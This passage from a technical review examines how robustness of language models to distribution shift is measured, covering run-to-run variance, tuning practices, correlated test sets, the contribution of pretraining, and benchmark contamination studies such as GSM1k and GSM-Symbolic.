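| Toxicity detection | AdvCivil +6.08, Implicit Hate −1.55, ToxiGen −0.85 | +1.23 |
| Natural language inference | ANLI −0.06, ContractNLI +3.88, WANLI +0.26 | +1.36 |
| Finding names in text | CoNLL −2.44, E-NER +2.83, WNUT +2.32 | +0.90 |
| Question answering | AdvQA −0.12, NewsQA +1.26, SearchQA +2.10 | +1.08 |

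The mean gain is 0.92 points and the median is 0.56. Without AdvCivil, a set of attacked comments, the mean falls to 0.55. AdvCivil is also worth looking at separately because a method that trains on perturbed inputs should do well on it whether or not it helps with natural shifts.

A paired t-test compares the mean gain with its standard error. The 15 gains have a standard deviation of 2.31, so

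t = 0.92 / (2.31 / √15) ≈ 1.5.

If FreeLB made no difference on average, a t at least this far from zero would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the mean gain runs from −0.4 to 2.2 points, so the data are compatible with a small loss, no effect or a useful gain.

The toxicity scores are also unreliable. In the June 2023 version of the paper, the source of all these figures, ordinary training and EDA have identical scores to two decimal places on all four toxicity datasets. Two different training methods would hardly produce this, so one row is probably a copying error. A second table in the same version is meant to repeat the ordinary-training results but has different toxicity scores, such as 50.67 instead of 57.47 on AdvCivil. With those scores, FreeLB wins on 10 of 15 datasets, with a mean gain of 1.67 points, a median of 1.26 and a t of about 1.8.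 The mean without AdvCivil is 0.87. Leaving out toxicity altogether gives a mean of 0.84 and a t of about 1.5. (Yuan and colleagues revised the paper in October 2023.)

FreeLB may well help a little, but these scores don't establish that it does. Even a true gain of one point would be small compared with the source drops of 16 to 44 points on the sentiment datasets.

### Variation between training runs

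The table in the BOSS paper has one score per method and dataset, with no measure of how much that score would vary between training runs. Fine-tuning involves chance because a random seed determines the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference. Accuracy on MNLI itself ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%.

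They then tested the same 100 models on HANS, a challenge set of sentence pairs with heavy word overlap. Some pairs swap subject and object. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On these pairs, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% across the models. A researcher who used a low-scoring run as the baseline and a high-scoring run to represent a new method could have reported a gain of up to 66.2 percentage points, even if the method had no effect.

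*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among these runs, one that uses sentence structure with some success and one that largely ignores word order. Juneja and colleagues separately found almost the same two groups by examining the weights. One can move between the weights of two models in the same group without passing through a region of high loss, but not between models in different groups. A mean over seeds can therefore describe a model that no run produced, which is a reason to publish the individual scores.

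HANS is a challenge set and an extreme case, but accuracy on natural data can also vary widely between runs, especially for small groups. With ordinary training on CivilComments, the standard deviation across repeated runs was 0.1 points for average accuracy and 3.6 points for worst-group accuracy. On Amazon reviews, it was 0.1 points for average accuracy and 0.8 points for accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile.

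Fine-tuning runs can get different test scores even when they are about equally good overall. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of BERT-base and BERT-large on MRPC, a small dataset of possible paraphrases. For BERT-base, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.80 points on the test set but only an estimated 0.21 points on the whole distribution the test set was drawn from. The runs were about equally good but got different test examples right. For BERT-large, the corresponding figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so some runs really were better than others.

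The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of one run, which makes it 1.1 points for BERT-base and 3.2 for BERT-large. FreeLB's gains across datasets have a standard deviation of 2.3, which lies between the two. This comparison is rough because the models and datasets differ, but run-to-run noise could explain much of the pattern of wins and losses. The original paper, *FreeLB* (2019), uses the median and standard deviation of five runs for its comparison on three small GLUE datasets, which is a better basis for claiming a gain.

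### Tuning on the target domain

Most methods have settings to choose, such as the perturbation size in FreeLB or the number of training steps. Picking the values that score best on the target domain uses target labels, even if the training set contains none.

Suppose that a new method has no effect and that scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. A researcher who tries 20 settings of the method and compares the best score with a single run of ordinary training will see an apparent gain of 1.9 points on average, twice FreeLB's average gain on BOSS.

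*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method for generalising to new domains is incomplete without a rule for choosing among its trained models. The paper introduces DomainBed, a common test environment for image classifiers with seven datasets, nine baseline algorithms and three selection rules. Carefully implemented ordinary training achieved state-of-the-art performance across all the datasets. This doesn't prove that the same holds for text, but it shows how easily researchers can mistake differences in set-up for progress.

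The selection rule can use held-out source data, or labelled data from a domain that is neither the source nor the final target. WILDS takes the second approach. For example, it chooses settings on reviews by one set of users and tests on reviews by another. The competition run by Fisch and colleagues provided development data for six of its 12 targets and hid the other six, so a team that tuned too closely to the known targets could expect to do worse on the hidden ones.

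The ordinary training used as a baseline should be set up as carefully as the new method. *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario* (2024) reran the no-augmentation baselines of earlier studies with better fine-tuning, mainly by training for longer. BERT's scores rose by 2 to 10% without any augmented data. The paper attributes the gains in those earlier studies to extra training time. In WILDS, two of the three robust methods succeeded on CivilComments because their implementation sampled comments from minority groups more often, so the right comparison would have been ordinary training with the same sampling.

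The systems being compared should also use the same pretrained model. The winning system in the question-answering competition scored 72.5, 10.7 points above the organisers' BERT baseline, but it used newer pretrained models. The result shows that the whole system was better, not how much any robustness technique contributed.

### Shifts that are not independent

Fifteen test datasets don't necessarily provide fifteen separate pieces of evidence. If a method's gains on n datasets have equal variances and an average correlation r with each other, their mean is only as precise as the mean of

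n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent gains. With 15 datasets and a correlation of 0.3, that is 2.9.

Datasets overlap in several ways. In GLUE-X, all four targets for sentiment analysis consist of reviews. SICK, a set of sentence pairs, is a target for two tasks, and two paraphrase datasets each serve as a target for the other. In the question-answering competition, three of the six training datasets and four of the 12 test datasets use passages from Wikipedia. Those four test datasets may contain new styles of question, but their passages come from a source already used in training.

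Edited test sets can contain less independent data than they seem to. The evaluation tool *aiXamine* (2025) includes a test of 9,592 sentences, made by rewriting the 872-sentence development set of the two-class SST in other styles, for example by replacing "do" with "doth". The test is exactly eleven times the size of the development set. A model that misjudges one version of a sentence is likely to misjudge others, so a standard error that treats all 9,592 sentences as independent would be too small.

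In BOSS, the three targets for a task all test the same fine-tuned model, so an unlucky run can affect all three. One remedy is to average the gains within each task and run the t-test on the five task averages. For FreeLB, this gives t = 3.8 and p ≈ 0.02 with the scores in the method comparison, which looks much stronger than the earlier result. With the alternative toxicity scores, it gives t = 1.9 and p ≈ 0.12.

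The higher value is probably partly due to luck. The task averages have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, but it would typically be about 1.3 if the 15 gains were unrelated, and larger if gains within a task were positively correlated. Five averages are too few to estimate this spread well, and the conclusion here depends on which toxicity scores are right. More tasks and repeated runs would help more than a different choice of test.

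### Averages and failing subgroups

On CivilComments, ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 92.2% but a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%. The average hides a serious failure for people who discuss a particular identity. *aiXamine* combines several tests into one "OOD Robustness Score", which can hide the same kind of problem.

Worst-case scores can exaggerate differences between groups, because the lowest of many noisy scores will be low even if the model is equally accurate on every group. In Amazon, average accuracy was 71.9%, and the user at the 10th percentile had 53.8%. Suppose every user had contributed 75 test reviews and the model's true accuracy were 71.9% for each of them. Chance alone would then put the 10th percentile at about 65%, which would account for about 7 points of the 18-point gap. The remaining 11 points would reflect real differences between users. Separating real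 differences from noise requires group sizes and confidence intervals.

An average over datasets can also depend heavily on one of them. In GLUE-X, human annotators led ELECTRA-large by an average of 5.5 points on the new test data. Almost half of that lead came from one of the eight tasks, judging whether sentences are grammatical. Humans scored 59.0 on it and the model 37.9, measured by correlation rather than accuracy. Without this task, the average lead was 3.3 points. On three tasks, at least one model beat the humans.

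Yang and colleagues also report the Friedman rank, which is a model's average position across tasks. Ranks avoid adding up scores on different scales, but they don't reflect the size of each difference, so a loss of 8 points can count the same as a loss of 0.1. On BOSS, for example, focal loss beat ordinary training on 8 of 15 targets, but its average change was negative because it lost 8.1 points on CoNLL.

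Ranking models by their relative fall in score is worse for most purposes. T5-small comes fifth of 19 models on GLUE-X by this measure, ahead of XLNet-large, although XLNet-large scored 4 points higher on the new test data.

### A reporting protocol

1. Choose the target datasets before training the models to be compared, and publish the rule. If difficulty is part of the rule, list the rejected candidates with their scores, and run the baseline afresh instead of reusing the scores from the selection.
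2. Report natural shifts separately from challenge sets and attacks, and flag any dataset that the model may have met in pretraining.
3. Give ordinary training the same pretrained model, data, sampling and number of tuning attempts as the new method.
4. State how settings and stopping points were chosen. Use source data or separate development domains, and keep the final targets closed until the choices are fixed.
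5. Repeat every method with several seeds and publish the score of each run. With five runs per method, the standard error of a difference would be about 0.5 points at BERT-base's level of variation on MRPC and 1.4 at BERT-large's.
6. For each dataset, give the source score, the target score and the difference from ordinary training. Add effective robustness or the target drop where the necessary models and data exist.
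7. Name the main summary measure in advance. Alongside an average over datasets, report the worst dataset and the worst subgroup, with the number of examples in each.
8. Calculate uncertainty over groups of related datasets, such as tasks, as well as over individual datasets. Repeat the calculation with each dataset left out in turn, and say so if the conclusion changes.

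## How much robustness comes from pretraining, and why?

Until about 2018, developers trained most of a text classifier from scratch on labelled examples, and only its word vectors came from unlabelled text. With BERT and later transformers, the whole network learns from unlabelled text before fine-tuning begins. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, tested whether this also makes models more robust. (They also tested whether models can recognise unfamiliar inputs, which is a separate skill.)

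### The 2020 comparison

They compared 13 models. Eight had older designs. One of these was a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, and another was DocQA, a reading comprehension system. The other six combined ready-made word vectors (word2vec or GloVe) with simple averaging, a convolutional network or an LSTM, which reads a text word by word and carries a running summary forward. The remaining five models were pretrained transformers: BERT Base, BERT Large, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT.

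They created shifts from seven datasets, either by splitting a dataset by its metadata or by pairing two similar datasets. They split Yelp restaurant reviews by cuisine, Amazon reviews by product category, the inference dataset MNLI by genre, and the reading comprehension dataset ReCoRD by news outlet (CNN and the Daily Mail). For STS-B, where a model rates how similar two sentences are, they used two sources of news text and two of captions. They paired SST, which contains sentences from professional film reviews, with IMDb, which contains full-length amateur reviews, training on each and testing on the other.

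In the best-known result, from STS-B, an LSTM's correlation with human ratings (times 100) fell from 75.7 to 38.3 when the captions described videos instead of still images, while RoBERTa's went from 94.2 to 94.3. On MNLI, BERT Base fine-tuned on telephone conversations scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

RoBERTa did not always do so well. When tuned on headlines, it scored 75.5 on MSRpar, another set of news sentences, which was 15.8 points below its score on headlines. RoBERTa tuned on MSRpar scored 86.8 there, so the target drop was 11.3 points, and the greater difficulty of MSRpar explains only a small part of the fall.

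The published scores give the following average drops, in points. (The average source drop and the average target drop are again equal.)

| Model | Sentence similarity (4 shifts) | Film reviews (2 shifts) | Restaurant reviews (12 shifts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with word2vec | 45.6 | 17.9 | 0.8 |
| Convolutional network with word2vec | 33.6 | 6.2 | 0.9 |
| BERT Base | 8.0 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| BERT Large | 11.0 | 4.8 | 0.9 |
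| RoBERTa | 5.8 | 3.1 | 0.9 |

The pretrained transformers lost far less than the other models on sentence similarity and somewhat less on film reviews. They had no advantage on restaurant reviews, because hardly any model lost anything. The ReCoRD results are similar, with DocQA, BERT Base and BERT Large all dropping by about 1.5 points on average. For MNLI and Amazon, the published results cover only pretrained transformers, so they can't show what pretraining contributed.

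Several of these pairs are too similar to test robustness. Reviews of Italian restaurants read much like reviews of Japanese ones. SST and IMDb are so similar that Yuan and colleagues later included only one of them in BOSS. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves observe that BERT Base performed well when moved between men's, women's and baby clothing on Amazon, but poorly when moved from baby clothing to music.

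Even the large gap on sentence similarity may not be entirely due to pretraining. The older models encode each sentence separately and compare the two vectors, whereas BERT reads both sentences together. A fairer test would use the same network with and without pretraining.

Hendrycks and colleagues also report that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can reduce robustness, but the evidence is slim. In the shift from CNN to the Daily Mail, DistilBERT lost 10.2 points and BERT Base lost 6.6, but their target drops were 1.9 and 1.5. On restaurant reviews, DistilBERT's scores rose slightly under the shifts.

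### Do larger models lose less?

Hendrycks and colleagues found that larger BERT and ALBERT models did not have smaller drops. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models of various sizes on questions about Wikipedia and similarly found no strong correlation between size and average effective robustness on 15 other datasets. Calderon and colleagues, however, found smaller drops in larger fine-tuned models.

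The difference in metrics can explain why the results of Awadalla and colleagues and those of Calderon and colleagues seem to conflict. If a larger model only moves up the trend line for ordinary models, its drop shrinks but its effective robustness stays at zero. The choice of task probably matters too, because Calderon and colleagues found improvement mainly in classification, while Awadalla and colleagues tested only question answering.

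Noise is a more likely explanation for the disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues than metrics or model sizes. On sentence similarity, over 60% of BERT Large's disadvantage comes from one shift, from headlines to MSRpar. The tables give only one score per model and shift, and results from fine-tuning BERT Large on a small dataset can vary considerably between runs. Metrics don't explain the disagreement because both studies used drops in performance. Model sizes don't explain it either, because BERT Base and BERT Large, with 110 and 340 million parameters, fall within the other study's range of 60 to 737 million for fine-tuned models.

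All of these fine-tuned models are small by current standards. Most recent studies of larger models use edited questions instead of natural shifts, so they answer a somewhat different question. Several of them find that size helps up to a point:

- *FLUKE* (2025) reports how much 11 kinds of edits to maths word problems, such as spelling errors, hurt three Llama 3.1 models. Its "unrobustness" score averages 10.4% for the model with 8 billion parameters, 3.8% for 70 billion and 5.4% for 405 billion. Adding negation remained hard at every size (22%, 17% and 18%).
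- *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) covers text split into unusual tokens, the word pieces that a model reads. On multilingual maths, the relative loss fell from 14.65% to 10.84% between 4 and 14 billion parameters, with most of the benefit by 8 billion.
- *Caliper* (2026) tests questions about cause and effect after changes to their wording. The average gap was 6.7 points for nine models with 70 to 671 billion parameters and 7.6 for five smaller ones. Models from 2025 and 2026 had gaps of 5.0 to 9.8 points, no better than those from 2024.

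Larger models are also not consistently more robust to misleading tuning data. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) tested instruction following in Llama models tuned on data in which 90% of examples contained a spurious pattern. After supervised fine-tuning, accuracy fell with size, from 33.8% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 33.4% for 8 billion and 31.4% for 70 billion. After DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, accuracy rose with size, from 35.8% to 37.2% and 38.2%.

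Two other studies test transfer to different data. In document search, *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) finds that out-of-distribution robustness improves with model size following a power law, but more slowly than search quality. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) tests reward models, which score other models' outputs, on images with text. The 8-billion-parameter model was more accurate overall than the 2- and 4-billion-parameter models, but all three did poorly on one of the harder shifts between datasets.

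A larger model is therefore usually a reasonable choice for accuracy on a new domain. There is much less evidence that size closes the gap between domains, and the question is still open for natural shifts in the largest models.

### More text or more varied text?

Pretraining on a lot of text isn't enough to make a model robust. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that GloVe learned from about 840 billion tokens and BERT from only about 3 billion, yet models with GloVe vectors were not the most robust in 2020. This comparison doesn't rule out that more text helps a transformer, because GloVe produces one fixed vector per word, whatever the context, and the rest of the network starts from random weights.

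RoBERTa is a better comparison. It has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on about 160 GB of text instead of 16 GB. Hendrycks and colleagues use its smaller drops in performance as evidence that larger and more diverse pretraining data helps. However, the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of diversity, and RoBERTa's training procedure also differed from BERT's.

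Researchers have to build the pretraining data themselves to separate the effect of its amount from that of its variety. *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) did this for images, testing mainly on a WILDS dataset of wildlife photographs. Effective robustness after fine-tuning depended mainly on the amount of pretraining data. Using a quarter as many classes, with four times as many images in each, made no difference.

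For text, *Beyond Scale* (2023) describes language models trained from scratch on patents, biomedical papers or both, using the same total number of tokens. The mixture scored highest on a measure of diversity (0.195, against 0.158 for patents and 0.168 for biomedical papers), and models trained on it did better on two collections of web text. The experiment covered many model sizes but only three training sets. It also can't rule out that the mixture helped because it is closer to web text than either part is, which would be a benefit of coverage rather than of diversity itself.

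#### An experiment with artificial text

Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) had more control in *Facts in Stats* because they generated the text. They used 100 "facts", each a pair of tokens that belong together, and ten templates. A template determines which filler tokens tend to follow each other and where the fact's two tokens go in the sequence. The diversity level is the share of templates in which each fact appears during training. At a level of 0.2, for example, each fact appears in two of the ten templates.

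The models were small four-layer transformers trained on these sequences. In the test, the model received the first half of a sequence, including the first token of a fact, and had to write the rest. The OOD test paired facts with templates in which the model had never seen them.

At every diversity level, the models eventually did perfectly on familiar combinations of fact and template. At low levels, they often failed on new combinations, and for some kinds of template more training did not help. When the position of the fact varied, models trained at levels of 0.1 or 0.2 learned where to put it slowly or not at all. When the filler patterns varied, models trained at levels below 0.3 got worse at predicting the filler as training went on.

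However, models usually took longer to learn facts that appeared in many templates, so an intermediate level of diversity was best for short training runs. High diversity helped only with enough training.

Weights that generalise perfectly exist at every diversity level, but training on low-diversity data doesn't find them. Behnia and colleagues traced this problem largely to the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, and the unembedding layer, which turns the final vectors into predictions. When both layers came from a model trained on diverse data, the rest of the network could learn to recall facts in new templates even from low-diversity data. If real language models behave similarly, this would help explain how varied pretraining text can protect a model later tuned on a narrow dataset.

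These results may be compatible with those of Ramanujan and colleagues. In the artificial text, the worst failures occurred at very low diversity. Large image collections may already be diverse enough that more diversity adds little.

#### Is it the training objective?

Predicting withheld words is a self-supervised objective, because the text itself provides the answers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that such objectives may themselves make models more robust, citing evidence from computer vision. Learning without labels can't be sufficient, because GloVe is also trained that way. Testing the idea properly would require training the same network on the same text with two different objectives, which none of the experiments above does.

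### Rare counterexamples in the tuning data

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) looked at the fine-tuning data instead. They fine-tuned models on MNLI and tested them on HANS, the challenge set of sentence pairs with heavy word overlap. They also fine-tuned models on QQP, a dataset of possible paraphrases from the website Quora, and tested them on PAWS, a challenge set of pairs that share their words but often differ in meaning. For example, "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" is not a paraphrase of "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

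They also trained BERT Base from random weights, the comparison missing from the 2020 benchmark. The table shows average accuracy (%) over five runs.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT Base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT Large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa Base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
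| RoBERTa Large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Pretraining raised accuracy on HANS from chance to 62.5%, and larger models and more pretraining text raised it further. On PAWS, pretraining made BERT Base slightly worse, and no model did better than guessing.

Tu and colleagues explain this with counterexamples in the fine-tuning data. MNLI contains 727 pairs, about 0.2% of the dataset, in which the second sentence uses only words from the first but doesn't follow from it. They suspect that pretrained models learn from these few examples and models trained from scratch don't.

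To check, they removed such pairs from MNLI, starting with those with the most word overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more, and most pretrained models were close to chance once 6.4% of the training data was gone. Removing the same number of random examples had no such effect. However, 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, so the models had evidently also learned from many pairs with only partial overlap.

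Other results fit this explanation:

- About 85% of the 727 pairs match one of the three sentence types in HANS. BERT Base scored 75.8% on that type and 59.1% and 52.7% on the other two.
- Accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The model took longer to learn the rare examples. A developer who stops training when the ID score levels off would miss most of this gain.
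- QQP has only 247 counterexamples of the PAWS type, and they are harder to learn. With about 12,000 training examples from the challenge set itself, models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS.

Training on several related datasets at once raised BERT Base's accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. The gain also depended on the counterexamples. When Tu and colleagues removed 228 of them from QQP, accuracy fell to 38.2%, compared with 44.3% when they removed 228 random examples.

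Tu et al. (2020) conclude that pretraining doesn't enable models to extrapolate to patterns missing from the fine-tuning data, but helps them learn patterns that appear in only a few examples. Their test sets, HANS and PAWS, each target one specific shortcut, so it's unclear how much of the robustness to natural shifts this ability explains. A new topic or medium can lower accuracy without making any shortcut misleading.

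The conclusion about extrapolation may also be too strong. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models learned abstract rules with roles that different tokens can fill. In the most extreme condition, each token always had the same role during training, so the training data contained no counterexamples. The test then reversed the roles. Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, but those with a larger vocabulary generalised well. Enough variety made counterexamples unnecessary, at least in this artificial setting.

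### What theory guarantees for in-context learning

In-context learning has no tuning set that could contain counterexamples, so the model has only its pretraining and the examples in the prompt. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025) prove in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* that these are enough to handle a shift under certain conditions.

They study regression, where each task is an unknown function. The prompt contains n examples of inputs with noisy outputs, and the transformer has to predict the output for a new input. Pretraining tasks come from a distribution π that mixes easy (smooth) and hard (rough) functions, and test tasks come from another distribution μ. The transformer's excess error is its mean squared error beyond what the noise makes unavoidable, and it satisfies

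excess error ≤ 4R × √((χ²(μ, π) + 1) × E) + 2G.

R is a limit on the size of the functions' values. E measures how much worse the transformer is on pretraining tasks than the best possible predictor, which combines the examples in the prompt with full knowledge of π. G is that predictor's average squared error on the test tasks. The chi-squared divergence χ²(μ, π) measures the shift, and χ²(μ, π) + 1 is the average of (μ/π)² over the pretraining tasks.

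Suppose the test tasks are a random sample from a particular 1% of the pretraining distribution. Then χ²(μ, π) + 1 is 100, and the first term is ten times as large as it would be without a shift. E has to be 100 times smaller to offset this. According to a second result in the paper, a large enough transformer with enough pretraining data can achieve this reduction.

Ma and colleagues bound the remaining quantity, G, for every task that pretraining could have produced. For functions of d variables with smoothness β, the error shrinks with the number of examples, n, at the rate n^(−2β/(2β+d)). With five variables, doubling the number of examples cuts the bound by 27% if β is 2 and by 35% if β is 4. The transformer achieves the faster rate on smoother functions without being given β. For a broad class of test distributions, no method can achieve a better rate, even if it is designed with knowledge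 of μ.

All this requires μ to lie within the support of π, meaning that pretraining could have produced every test task, however rarely. Otherwise, χ²(μ, π) is infinite and the bound is useless. The theorem also assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest error on the pretraining data, which nobody can guarantee in practice. Ma and colleagues add that fine-tuning may still help if the model is too small, the pretraining data too limited, the shift too large, or the test tasks outside the support.

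In simulations, they trained a 24-layer transformer on functions with random coefficients between −1 and 1. Its error hardly changed when they drew the test coefficients only from 0 to 1, a shift within the support of the training distribution. They also tested coefficients from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 2, which go outside the support. They plot the errors for these two cases but make no specific claim about robustness outside the support.

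For language models, the support condition is hard to check. A user would need to know whether the pretraining text included anything like their task, and developers often don't disclose that text.

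## What is out of distribution for a model trained on the public web?

Most of the dataset pairs described so far are used to fine-tune a model on one dataset and test it on the other. Both datasets are usually public, and many have been on the web for years. A model pretrained on a large web crawl may therefore have been trained on both, including the answers. In that case, the test dataset is out of distribution only relative to the fine-tuning data.

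Pretraining can raise a model's test score in two ways. A model trained on millions of tweets will handle new tweets better, which benefits its users. Contamination, the presence of test examples or close copies of them in the training data, also raises the score, but this gain does not carry over to users' own text.

Contamination can make a source drop look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose a model's true scores are 80 on the source and 70 on the target. If contamination adds 8 points to the source score, the drop looks like 18 points instead of 10. If it adds 8 points to the target score, the drop looks like 2. If it adds 8 points to both, the measured drop is still 10, but each score is 8 points too high.

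Outsiders can rarely check for contamination, because developers seldom publish their pretraining data. Even with access to the data, contamination is hard to detect. *TinyGSM* (2023) describes a training set of 11.0 million unique maths questions that GPT models had generated. Those models might have memorised test questions from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021, so the researchers looked for overlap. Only 22 generated questions shared a run of 13 words with the GSM8K test set, but about 38,000 shared a run of eight. Neither search would catch a paraphrase, and the paper calls detecting anything beyond exact matches an open problem.

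### Text written after the training cutoff

The simplest remedy is to test a model on text, such as news articles, written after its training cutoff (the date of the latest text in its training data), because the model can't have memorised it.

A model can already have read most of what an article published after its training cutoff says, since new text often quotes or recycles old text. The stated cutoff may also apply only to pretraining, while later tuning used newer data. If a model scores lower on new text, it may be because it can no longer rely on memorised answers, because the language or the facts have changed, or because the new examples are harder.

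Dates help to tell these explanations apart. If contamination is the cause, each model's scores should fall abruptly at its own training cutoff. Changes in language and topics should produce a more gradual decline. Difficulty should affect all models alike, including old ones for which every test example is new. This comparison only works for a while, because the next generation of models will train on the same text.

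### Freshly written copies of a benchmark

Researchers can also commission new questions that imitate an old benchmark, as *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did for GSM8K. Annotators saw three GSM8K examples of the intended difficulty before writing each problem, and they used no language models. Of the 2,108 problems they wrote, 1,375 passed all quality checks. The final set, GSM1k, contains 1,205 of these, chosen so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

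GSM1k is meant to come from the same distribution as GSM8K. A lower score on it therefore suggests that the GSM8K score is inflated, and says nothing directly about domain shift. The inference depends on the two sets being equally hard, which Zhang and colleagues tested in several ways:

- They showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k and asked for the odd one out. People found it 21.83% of the time, against 20% by guessing. With 1,205 attempts, guessing would miss 20% by at least that much about one time in nine.
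- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 from GSM1k.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets. (Models this weak solve few such problems, so this check could easily miss a difference.)

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower on GSM1k at almost every model size. The leading models of mid-2024, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini models, showed little or no gap. For a model with 85% accuracy, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so chance could explain a gap of 2 points but is unlikely to explain a gap of 8.

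#### Is the gap due to memorisation?

Zhang and colleagues found that models with a larger gap between their GSM8K and GSM1k accuracy also tended to assign a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K test set (Spearman's r² = 0.36). This suggests that some models had partly memorised it. *Excess Separability* (2026) argues that other explanations fit the gap equally well. GSM1k may be harder in some way that nobody matched, or models may have overfitted to GSM8K's conventions without having been trained on the test questions. The paper proposes checking how well superficial features alone distinguish the two sets, and the matching worked if they do no better than chance.

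A uniform difference in difficulty is the least likely of these explanations, because models with similar GSM8K scores would then have similar gaps, and they did not. Familiarity with GSM8K's conventions is harder to rule out. Which of the other two explanations is correct matters less for predicting performance on other text, since neither benefit would carry over.

Even the models with large gaps had learned something general. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems.

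The leading models may show no gap because their developers filtered the data more carefully, or because strong models solve new problems even if they have seen the test. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it would be odd for Mistral to have filtered the data more carefully for only its largest model. A model that can solve 95% of the problems unaided can gain at most 5 points from memorising the rest, so a small gap is weak evidence that its training data was clean.

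GSM1k is of little use for evaluating models from 2026. The best models already had reported scores above 95% on GSM8K in June 2024. Zhang and colleagues also committed to publishing GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest, and once published it could enter training data like any other benchmark.

### Altered versions of known problems

Changing a known problem takes less work than writing a new one. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates in which the names and numbers could vary. They generated 50 versions of each question, which made 50 test sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models on them. A model that had merely memorised the original questions should do worse on the altered ones, although these are edited test examples and not a natural shift.

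The table shows the six models whose results they plot. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the fall divided by the standard deviation across the 50 sets.

| Model | Original 100 (%) | Average over 50 altered sets (%) | Standard deviation | Fall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b | 87.0 | 79.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0 | 82.5 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
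| Mathstral-7b | 80.0 | 74.0 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Llama3-8b | 74.0 | 74.6 | 2.9 | −0.2 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesise that language models can't reason logically and instead replicate reasoning steps from their training data. The table gives little support for such a general claim. Two of the six models' scores did not fall meaningfully, and for two others the original score is within the range that a set of 100 questions could produce by chance.

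#### The statistical replies

ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* used the paper as a case study in weak statistics. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, then reran 20 of the open models. They fitted a regression for each model that gives every template its own level of difficulty, so that 50 versions of one question don't count as 50 independent questions:

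logit P(correct) = a + b × altered + u(template).

"Altered" is 1 for a new version and 0 for the original, and b is the effect of the alteration. This effect differed significantly from zero for 8 of the 20 models, without correction for running 20 tests. Chance alone would produce about one such result, so the effect is probably real for some of the eight.

But the altered questions also contain larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues measure this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in a question. In the example that Mirzadeh and colleagues print, the original question gives a child 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 rings, and a tube of balls brings the total to 62 toys, so the tube held 14 balls. The logarithms of 31, 8, 9 and 62 add up to 5.1. The template made from this question requires a total of at least 100 and an answer of at least 85. A version with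 60, 50 and 40 toys and a total of 250 has a sum of 7.5. A model may get this version wrong because the arithmetic is harder, not because the question is unfamiliar.

Długosz and colleagues tried four alternative prompts that changed the wording or format of the worked examples. For five of the eight models, the effect was no longer significant under any of the four. The size of the numbers accounted for half of the cases that were still significant.

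These replies weaken the original claim but don't establish the opposite. With only 100 templates, a real drop of a few points can easily fail to reach statistical significance. Długosz and colleagues also left out the OpenAI models and tested no models newer than those in the original study, so their results aren't evidence about current models.

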